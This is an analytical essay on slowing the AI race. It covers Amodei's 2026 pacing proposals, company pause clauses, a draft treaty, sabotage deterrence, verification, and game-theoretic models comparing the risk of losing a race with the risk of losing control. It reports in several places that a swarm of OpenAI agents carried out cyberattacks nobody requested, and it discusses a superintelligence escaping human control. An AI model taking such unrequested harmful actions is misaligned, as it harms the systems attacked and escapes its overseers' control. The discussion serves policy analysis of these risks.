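In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry down. Progress had become much faster since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on the company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

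1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

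Embedded evaluators need not slow a company much, so Anthropic can accept them on its own. Limits on progress would slow it more, so Amodei wants competitors to be bound as well. According to Bauschard, Amodei's essay argues that even if the democracies slow down together, they can do so only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. But if, as he estimates, the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, the democracies could gain a year at most by slowing down alone, and they would use up their whole lead doing it. To get two years, they would have to widen the lead or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei wants to do both. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would be much harder without an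 agreement with China.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on the pace of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

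Anthropic also took several measures alone. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, and was trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period.

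Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research went on, though he thinks his model somewhat understates the effect. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians from a model and very uncertain, but they suggest that a rule on how companies use new models can matter more than a longer delay to one training run.

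The six-week delay is a weak signal by Kydd's standard. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of training and switched its computers to other work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose such a public false claim. Embedded evaluators, the first of Amodei's steps, could settle such doubts and make later concessions more believable. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. A leader may gain from rules that slow its challengers, so its support for those rules is less informative than a challenger's would be.

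On 6 December, Amodei ruled out a pause by Anthropic or the American industry alone. He said he would support a global pause that others could verify, as 杨 reports, but thought it very unlikely, especially a lasting one. He still wanted governments to try. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he preferred to slow AI worldwide through a mix of measures, including national regulation and chip controls. His position makes a halt conditional on others joining but accepts a limited unilateral slowdown.

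Some people who share Amodei's fears think one company should stop anyway. Geoffrey Irving, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that the danger is so great that no one should be doing research to make frontier models more capable, and that if one lab stops, it becomes easier for others to follow. This second claim is more plausible among labs whose staff know one another and read the same evidence than between governments that distrust each other.

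### Competitors in company safety policies

Several companies once made promises to pause that did not mention competitors, as Senator Sanders reminded them in a letter quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause or delay its models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025 OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of a model that reached a "critical" level of danger until it had strong enough safeguards.

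Developers' safety policies now depend more on what competitors do. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It now plans to delay dangerous work mainly when it has a significant lead, and it separately lists the measures it would like the whole industry to adopt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

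Clauses like these protect a company from falling behind because it alone shows restraint, but they can also let one reckless competitor give the others grounds to relax. Standards could then fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a scheme meant to spread caution instead. If one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company pauses some of its work, the other members are told and pause similar work, and all of them resume only once adequate safety measures are in place. No member loses its position to another by reporting a danger honestly. But the scheme needs a trustworthy test and protection from competition law, and it doesn't restrain companies outside it.

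### A treaty, threatened sabotage and mutual restraint

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 applies the same principle to governments. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous work together and keep the AI applications that are already safe. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4. It would require monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

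The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, to keep it at a registered site open to inspectors. The limit is low so that nobody could quickly reach the ban's threshold with an unregistered cluster. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach it. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training. A serious drawback of these conditions is that inspectors would have to watch many laboratories and companies that have no interest in superintelligence.

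*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of a treaty. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might secretly corrupt its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states already have reason to do this, and they combine the threat with continued competition and controls on the spread of chips.

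Sabotage makes racing alone less rewarding. If it cut the value of racing alone in the earlier prisoner's dilemma from 4 to 2, below the 3 for joint restraint, the game would become a stag hunt. A democracy that had stopped its own work could still threaten sabotage, so a rival that ignored the taboo would not necessarily gain a lasting lead.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either side would believe the threat. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or be sure when to strike, because no obvious threshold separates a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misunderstanding could start a war. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it. Covert sabotage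 avoids some of these problems, but a government cannot easily deter a project with a threat it wants to keep secret.

Mazarr, of the research organization RAND, would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and coordinate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and data centres harder to damage. These measures are meant to ensure that an attacker could not escape retaliation. Mazarr considers that assurance the true source of peace between the nuclear powers.

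Mazarr's plan calls for mutual restraint in the use of force, and neither side would have to stop building AI. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that neither side could gain total dominance at any single moment. If he is right, the contest is a repeated game and there is time for reciprocity to work. Premise 1 of the objection would also be weaker, because a lead would seldom be decisive. His plan is less helpful if AI improves itself very quickly, and it does little to prevent a loss of control in a project that both governments have promised not to attack.

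### What inspectors could and could not check

The proposals for a joint halt or slowdown all depend on verification, which is easiest for the physical parts of AI. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that one country could use alone and others that need both countries to cooperate.

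| What an agreement would limit | How inspectors could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Register each chip as it leaves one of the few factories able to make it | Chips sold before the register began, and smuggled ones |
| Large data centres | Use satellite images and electricity records, then visit | Sites hidden inside other facilities, and many small ones |
| Large training runs | Examine records of chip use and repeat part of the work | Training disguised as ordinary use of a model |
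| Conduct inside companies | Place evaluators among the staff and protect whistleblowers | Projects that managers hide from them |
| Better algorithms | Interview researchers and follow where they work | Ideas and small experiments |

Embedded evaluators could see things that satellites cannot, such as whether a company is using a new model to design the next one. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Rival countries would find it harder to introduce such evaluators. A Chinese evaluator with the access of an Anthropic employee could learn valuable secrets, and American officials would suspect espionage, as Chinese officials would of an American evaluator in a Chinese lab. Inspectors from a third country might be more acceptable, or each government could rely on its own evaluators for details and let foreigners check only chips and electricity.

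Research is the largest gap in an agreement to limit chips, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a given result requires and so weaken the limit over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a limit set at a hundredth of the dangerous amount of computing power would lose its safety margin in about four and a half years. Progress now depends on AI as well as human researchers, so the margin could disappear sooner. An agreement would have to slow this research or keep lowering its limits.

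Building an inspection system also takes time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic pointed out that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build and added, "We don't have that long." A first agreement might therefore have to rely on what governments can already observe, such as the construction of very large data centres, while they develop better methods of verification.

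### Secret cheating and breakout

Past enforcement gives reason to doubt that a chip register would catch every chip. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China despite American export controls. That is enough to power very roughly a million H100s, and the draft treaty would require registration of more than 16. But the smugglers were evading controls that China had never accepted. Under a treaty, inspectors could also look for the chips inside China, and a data centre that uses as much power as a city is much harder to hide than a shipment of chips.

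Inspectors can miss some violations of a treaty, but they must find a dangerous project before it succeeds, and potential violators must worry about being caught. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding a secret project each month, independently of the month before, they would have a 74% chance of finding it within six months and a 93% chance within a year. That would probably deter a violator who needed a year. It would deter one who needed two months much less, because the chance of being caught in time would be only 36%.

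Breakout is harder to prevent because a government can do it openly. It could expel the inspectors and restart its largest data centres the same day. The others would know at once, so they would lose only the time it took them to restart. The greatest danger is that one side could restart much faster. Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 says the democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. If the United States and China both kept their chips, the United States could probably train a very large model sooner. On those grounds, China has at least as much reason to fear breakout as the United States does.

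Countries can guard against breakout in two conflicting ways. If they all keep their data centres and researchers ready, none gains much by leaving first, but they all stay close to the threshold and the agreement could collapse within weeks. If they dismantle their largest clusters, everyone has more warning, but a hidden cluster becomes more valuable. Aschenbrenner made a similar point about the last few nuclear weapons. A treaty could begin with the first approach and move to the second as inspectors became more confident that there were no hidden clusters.

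### A taboo that becomes a bargain

Conditional restraint also makes it harder to establish a taboo against building superintelligence, because a government that says "we will build it if you do" has admitted that building it can be justified.

Some evidence suggests that putting a price on bad behaviour can weaken the norm against it. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine, perhaps because parents had come to see lateness as a service they could buy. Governments facing a possible catastrophe are a very different case, but officials who spent years preparing to resume work on superintelligence might also stop thinking of it as wrong.

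Poison gas is a more relevant comparison. Many countries that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first, so their legal commitment was conditional. The moral taboo against gas still grew stronger over time. A taboo can therefore coexist with a threat to retaliate, perhaps because people blame the side that breaks the rule first.

But a government that answers a gas attack with gas harms its enemy, while one that answered a rival's superintelligence project by finishing its own would, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, endanger everyone, including itself. A threat to do so would be hard to believe. Sanctions, cyberattacks on the project or resuming work below the forbidden threshold would be better responses, because they would punish the violator without requiring anyone else to break the taboo.

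### Export controls and the appearance of containment

Amodei combines his offer to China with measures to hold it back. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to Chinese buyers, and to stop smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Chinese technology commentator calls it contradictory to seek cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

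The two aims are compatible from an American point of view, because a longer lead also protects the United States if China refuses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. The controls also give Washington something to trade.

But the controls make the offer less believable to China. By Kydd's reasoning, a concession builds trust only if a state bent on dominance would not make it. Such a state would gladly slow down a little if its rival had to slow down much more. Amodei wrote that the measures could widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", which Chinese officials could easily read as the purpose of the plan. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that Beijing might move against Taiwan if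 it thought American companies were close to AGI.

Washington could reduce this problem by making the controls conditional too. It could promise to relax them in stages as China accepted inspections, starting with chips for uses such as medicine, and to restore them if China cheated. China would then gain something from restraint beyond a promise of safety. Amodei has not proposed this. In *Part 2* he wants international coordination "while also holding the line on export controls", which preserves the lead but gives China less reason to agree.

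## Weighing a lead against the risk of losing control

If China refuses every offer, a democratic government has to choose between racing and holding back alone. A simple formula can compare the danger of losing the race with that of losing control.

Let a safe victory be worth 1 and a disaster 0, where a disaster means that someone loses control of a superintelligence. A safe victory by the rival is worth *v*, which normally lies between the two. If both sides race, *c* is the chance of disaster, and *w* is the democracies' chance of winning if there is no disaster. If the democracies hold back and the rival goes on, *h* is the chance of disaster, and otherwise the rival wins. The two policies are then worth:

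Racing: (1 − *c*)(*w* + (1 − *w*)*v*)

Holding back alone: (1 − *h*)*v*

Verified joint restraint needs two more assumptions. The first is that a world without a winner is worth halfway between 1 and *v*, because the two sides stay roughly equal. The second is that a 5% chance of disaster remains, because inspectors might miss something. All the figures in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

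| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if both race (*c*) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Democracies' chance of winning (*w*) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Worth of a rival's victory (*v*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of disaster if only the rival races (*h*) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Worth of racing** | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| **Worth of holding back alone** | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| **Worth of verified joint restraint** | 0.71 | 0.86 |

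The objection to unilateral restraint is right in the first case and wrong in the second, mostly because *c* and *v* differ. If only *c* rises to 0.5 in the first case, the value of racing falls to 0.45, still above the 0.40 for holding back. If only *v* rises to 0.8, racing is worth 0.67 and holding back 0.64. The result reverses only if both rise. The chance of winning matters much less. In the second case, even a side that was certain to win would get only 0.50 by racing.

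The two risks matter only in comparison with each other. Holding back alone is better when

*v* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)*v*) > (1 − *c*) / (1 − *h*)

The right-hand side is the chance of avoiding disaster in a race, divided by the chance of avoiding it if only the rival races. If *c* and *h* are equal, this ratio is 1, and racing is better for anyone who prefers winning to losing, however great the danger. Someone who thinks disaster is 90% likely whatever the democracies do therefore has no reason to stop alone. The case for stopping alone requires that doing so makes disaster less likely.

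Because *v* depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as how bad defeat would be, a person who dreads a Chinese victory but thinks extinction far worse should use a high *v*. If disaster is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory, *v* is 0.5. If it is four times as far below, *v* is 0.8. At the other extreme, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. If their *v* were 0.1, they would be following the formula correctly, because a race with a 50% chance of disaster would be worth 0.41 to them and holding back alone would be worth at most 0.10.

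Joint restraint is best in both cases, but the rival might cheat. Suppose successful cheating leaves the democracies in the same position as if they had held back alone. In the first case, an agreement is still better than racing if the chance of such cheating is below about 26%. In the second case, the democracies should sign however likely cheating is, because even holding back alone is better for them than racing.

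### Models in which racers choose how careful to be

The formula treats *c* as fixed, but racers can make a race more or less dangerous. Most later models of this are based on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for a rival's success, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. In the terms used above, *v* is 1 − *e*.

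When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks, *n* is the number of teams, and *e* is the enmity between them, which is 1 when each team considers another's victory as bad as a disaster. If μ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5, so disaster is 50% likely. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. With five teams at that lower enmity, the chance of disaster is 60%.

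A low *v* therefore makes defeat look worse and also makes the race itself more dangerous. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled away corresponds to a *v* close to 0, which in this model leads racers to take the greatest risks.

Knowing teams' capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. In the model, with two teams, maximum enmity and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. The inspections on which conditional restraint depends could therefore add to the danger if they reveal that the race is close without stopping it.

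Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this last result depends on how decisive a small lead is. In their model, the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. If its performance is 0.1 higher, it wins 52% of the time when their measure of decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. Knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness is high, but safer when it is low, because states that discover a wide gap then compete less.

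The atomic bomb is one of their examples. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates were much better, and the United States was spending heavily and pressing ahead. This fits the model, but by then the United States was at war with Germany, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness.

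*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over many rounds. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A state that is far behind tends to give up. If enmity is high, a state that is only somewhat behind takes the greatest risks, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. American export controls might therefore make Chinese developers less careful by keeping them behind but still in contention. If enmity is moderate, however, a close race is more dangerous than one in which a state is somewhat behind.

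Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make disaster more likely. In one of their examples, where enmity between the two states is low, both always deploy their most powerful version of the technology if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above that level, the state behind can do better by waiting. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore increase the total danger by leading both states to deploy, although larger improvements reduce it.

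### Whether greater danger produces restraint

The models of 2025 and 2026 differ on whether a worse disaster would make states more careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Suppose a working system is worth 10 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it uses resources worth 1 and carries a 20% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 100. Deploying first is then worth 8 − 20 − 1, or −13, and coming second is worth −20, so each side rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose. If each side would lose 1,000 in the disaster, the figures are −193 and −200. The gap is still 7, because a side's expected loss from the disaster is the same whether it deploys first or comes second. Tan calls the conditions in which states race towards an expected loss the "suicide region".

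This result depends on assuming that waiting doesn't make the disaster less likely, which amounts to making *c* and *h* equal. Tan relaxes the assumption in one direction, for a developer that thinks itself safer than its rival. That developer has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium" and which grows with the severity of the disaster. If a second racer instead adds to the danger by hurrying the first, the severity of the disaster becomes a reason to hold back. The model can't show this because the game ends as soon as one side deploys.

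Under Tan's formulas, requiring the winner to give the other side 45% of the prize would make going first no longer worthwhile in this example. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the peaceful benefits with China is somewhat similar, but it comes only after the United States has secured its lead.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more hopeful. According to Tan's summary, it found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. In their model states choose before the race starts, while in Tan's they are already racing. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes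 instead that any country that pauses alone loses security. But its model assumes that governments value relative capability over absolute safety, which is a very high *k* in Grieco's terms, so the result follows almost directly from the assumption.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms and find that whether they race or hold back depends on how dangerous racing is. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper studies. If it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, and if it is high, racing is not stable. For example, suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, and safety research advances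 half as fast as the firms could. Keeping pace with safety research would give them 10% growth, so they would do better to slow down together if racing carried more than about a 10% risk of disaster each year.

In the restrained outcome, the leader sometimes stops alone, out of self-interest, while the other firm catches up. The leader can risk this because a firm that falls behind still earns profits. A state facing permanent defeat would have less reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide their most advanced systems.

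Roussel and colleagues give formulas for how bad a disaster would have to be for a state to pause. For a winner-takes-all contest, they measure the cost of disaster in multiples of the value of victory. With two evenly matched states and little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that a state would join its rival in a pause if the cost were above 1.6, but would pause alone only above 8.9. A leader with an 88% chance of winning would pause alone at 1.4, while the laggard would do so only at about 16. This asymmetry helps explain the outcome they call "Subversion", in which only the leader pauses. Greater uncertainty about the technology lowers the thresholds. For evenly matched states, doubling it cuts the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 2.2.

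### How much restraint by one side reduces the danger

The comparison depends on whether *h* is much lower than *c*, and a few recent models address this directly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period in which AI advances from automating software work to surpassing human scientists. If the labs race, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that suits them all, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

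Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model is therefore evidence about how the danger might change with speed, not about how large it is. The model also assumes that the danger ends once the labs reach the final stage, which favours taking longer to get there.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) extends this kind of model to include a foreign rival that keeps racing. Without a rival, the leading country's labs would devote 0.06% of their computing power to making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe at home would be 6%. At that share, they would lose the lead to a rival after about 14 months. The smallest share that keeps the lead is 0.85%, with a 72% chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world. The safest share is 2.5%, which lowers that chance to 57%, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from the rival.

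In this model, going too slowly can be more dangerous than going somewhat faster, probably because the rival has more time to cause a catastrophe before the leader finishes. This supports Amodei's preference for slowing down without giving up the lead. But even the best policy one side can follow alone leaves the chance of catastrophe above one half, so the result is also a strong reason to try to bring the rival into an agreement.

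*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates that a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period would multiply the chance of survival by about 1.19, because early models are not very dangerous and safety research continues during the pause. A pause that starts after about 13 months would increase the risk, since developers would spend the extra year with a much more dangerous system already in existence. Chips would also accumulate during a pause and allow faster progress afterwards, so even an early pause could increase the risk if danger grows more than in proportion to speed.

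### Whether a lead would be decisive

A rival's victory matters most if it would give the rival a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the case for racing holds only if such an advantage is possible, the United States can obtain it in time, and trying is still its best option after other countries have reacted.

The main argument that a short lead could be decisive relies on AI that improves itself. If AI capability doubled every year, a six-month lead would make the leader's systems about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubled every month, the same lead would make them 64 times as capable. Astral Codex Ten argues that the race has a real winner only in this kind of sudden takeoff, since otherwise the country behind would just have slightly worse AI. That may be too reassuring, because even a small advantage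 in finding software flaws or tracking submarines could decide a war.

Mateusz doubts that even a huge technological gap would let one country impose its will on another without causing morally unacceptable harm. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to secure the governments it wanted. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have driven off every attempt to make contact with Stone Age technology. The island is a weak example, since nobody has wanted to conquer it enough to accept the deaths involved. The wars are better evidence, but they show that it is hard to occupy a country, not that it is hard to disarm one. American forces defeated Iraq's army within weeks in 2003 and failed only afterwards. A state with a decisive lead might only need to destroy its rival's weapons, which is closer to Powell's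 condition that a lead must be usable as force.

The closest historical test is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from the first atomic bomb test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Astral Codex Ten argues that this dominance was enough to win the Second World War, although Japan was already losing badly and historians still dispute how much the bombs hastened its surrender. The monopoly achieved much less against the Soviet Union. The Soviets tightened their control of Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The Americans sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they supplied West Berlin by air rather than fight their way in.

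The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into domination partly because it had very few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Its leaders were also unwilling to start another war and kill huge numbers of civilians. Superintelligence might remove the two military obstacles if it could rapidly produce weapons that disabled an enemy without mass casualties. Leaders' willingness to attack would still depend on who was in charge. Another government with the same monopoly might have used it, so the example is more reassuring about an American lead than about a Chinese one.

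The monopoly was also hard to keep. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. A month before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for one. Spies could gain even more by stealing AI. Stafford and colleagues note that a thief who steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon itself, while one who steals a physical weapon's design still has to build it. A stolen AI model falls between the two, because running many copies takes many advanced chips.

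If leads tend not to last, victory and defeat are both temporary, and *v* moves closer to 1. The danger of losing control does not necessarily shrink with the value of the lead. As Mateusz points out, an AI system might be able to destabilize civilization without being reliable enough to help any country dominate the others. In that case, a country that raced would take on most of the risk and gain little of the benefit.

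### Estimates of losing control

Expert estimates of the danger vary widely. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% risk partly on Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was about 5%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and forecasters with strong records gave less than 0.4%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is much higher, though it comes from someone who works on the problem at a leading lab.

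The surveys are old for a fast-moving field, and their respondents had not seen AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The questions were also about the danger in general. A government needs separate estimates of the danger if it races and if it holds back while a rival continues, and it can't get either from an overall figure of 5% or 10%. The next table shows how much these two estimates matter if the democracies have an 80% chance of winning a race that avoids disaster.

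| Chance of disaster if both race | Chance if only the rival races | Holding back alone is better if *v* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0.97 |
| 15% | 10% | 0.93 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 90% | Never, unless defeat is as good as victory |

With the lower estimates, stopping alone makes sense only to someone who thinks a disaster would be far worse than defeat. A threshold of 0.93 means that disaster must be about 14 times as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. Some people hold that view, especially those who count the future generations that extinction would prevent. A government concerned mainly with its living citizens probably would not.

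The events of 2026 are a reason to revise the older estimates upwards. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, which Amodei cited in calling for a slowdown, show that capable systems can take harmful actions that nobody requested, and that a leading developer's safeguards can fail to prevent them. But people discovered and survived those attacks, so they are not evidence that a system can permanently escape human control, let alone that a superintelligence would want to. They also don't show how much safer a government would be if it stopped and its rival went on, since a Chinese developer's agents could carry out similar attacks.

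The speed-up in AI research leaves less time to find and correct dangerous behaviour, which raises *c*, but it also makes a given lead more valuable. People who already feared either losing control or losing to China can therefore see the speed-up as confirming their fear.

Researchers also disagree about whether governments would respond to a serious accident. Tan expects even a disaster short of extinction to leave the race unchanged, because the winner would still get the prize. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that governments' fear of AI has grown since 2023. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety and a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in Britain. But official concern can also fall, as it did when President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

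### What a Chinese victory would be worth

People who agree about the technology can still disagree about *v*, because it depends on moral judgements as well as predictions. Those who put *v* near 0 usually expect a Chinese victory to be permanent. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts both extinction and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes, because either would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

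China's record gives some support to this fear. Since 2017 the government has detained, by many estimates, a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. It has also crushed organized opposition in Hong Kong. Robot police, which Aschenbrenner fears, would make such repression harder to resist.

Astral Codex Ten argues the opposite, that the choice between Xi Jinping and an American president would matter less than whether humanity survived. It claims that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared they would revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled superintelligence. Such a ruler would also have so much wealth that making everyone rich would cost almost nothing, and any leader who was not actively sadistic would let people enjoy it. If this is right, *v* is close to 1.

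The argument rests on too confident a view of what rulers want. Governments have persecuted people for their religion or private lives even when those people posed no threat, and a ruler who feared nothing would have no practical reason to stop. Wealth would not give people back the right to criticize or replace their rulers. But the argument shows that a Chinese victory need not reproduce today's repression on a larger scale, because some of that repression comes from the party's insecurity.

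China's aims matter too. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party seemed interested mainly in particular uses of AI and in national leadership, which is different from seeking to rule the world. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and its economic growth has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. But China also claims Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, and a government's ambitions may grow with its power. A Taiwanese voter therefore has good reason to choose a much lower *v* than a Brazilian voter.

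The comparison also depends on what an American victory would bring. Katzke and Futerman warn that a race could destroy democracy in the winning country. Suppose that a free world is worth 1, a lasting dictatorship is worth 0.4 whoever runs it, and a Chinese victory would certainly bring dictatorship. If an American victory would certainly keep the world free, a Chinese victory would be worth two-fifths as much. If an American victory had a 30% chance of bringing dictatorship, it would be worth 0.82, and a Chinese victory would be worth about half as much. At 60%, a Chinese victory would be worth more than three-fifths as much. Making American institutions harder to capture would therefore increase the value of winning, and would be worthwhile even if the country decided not to race.

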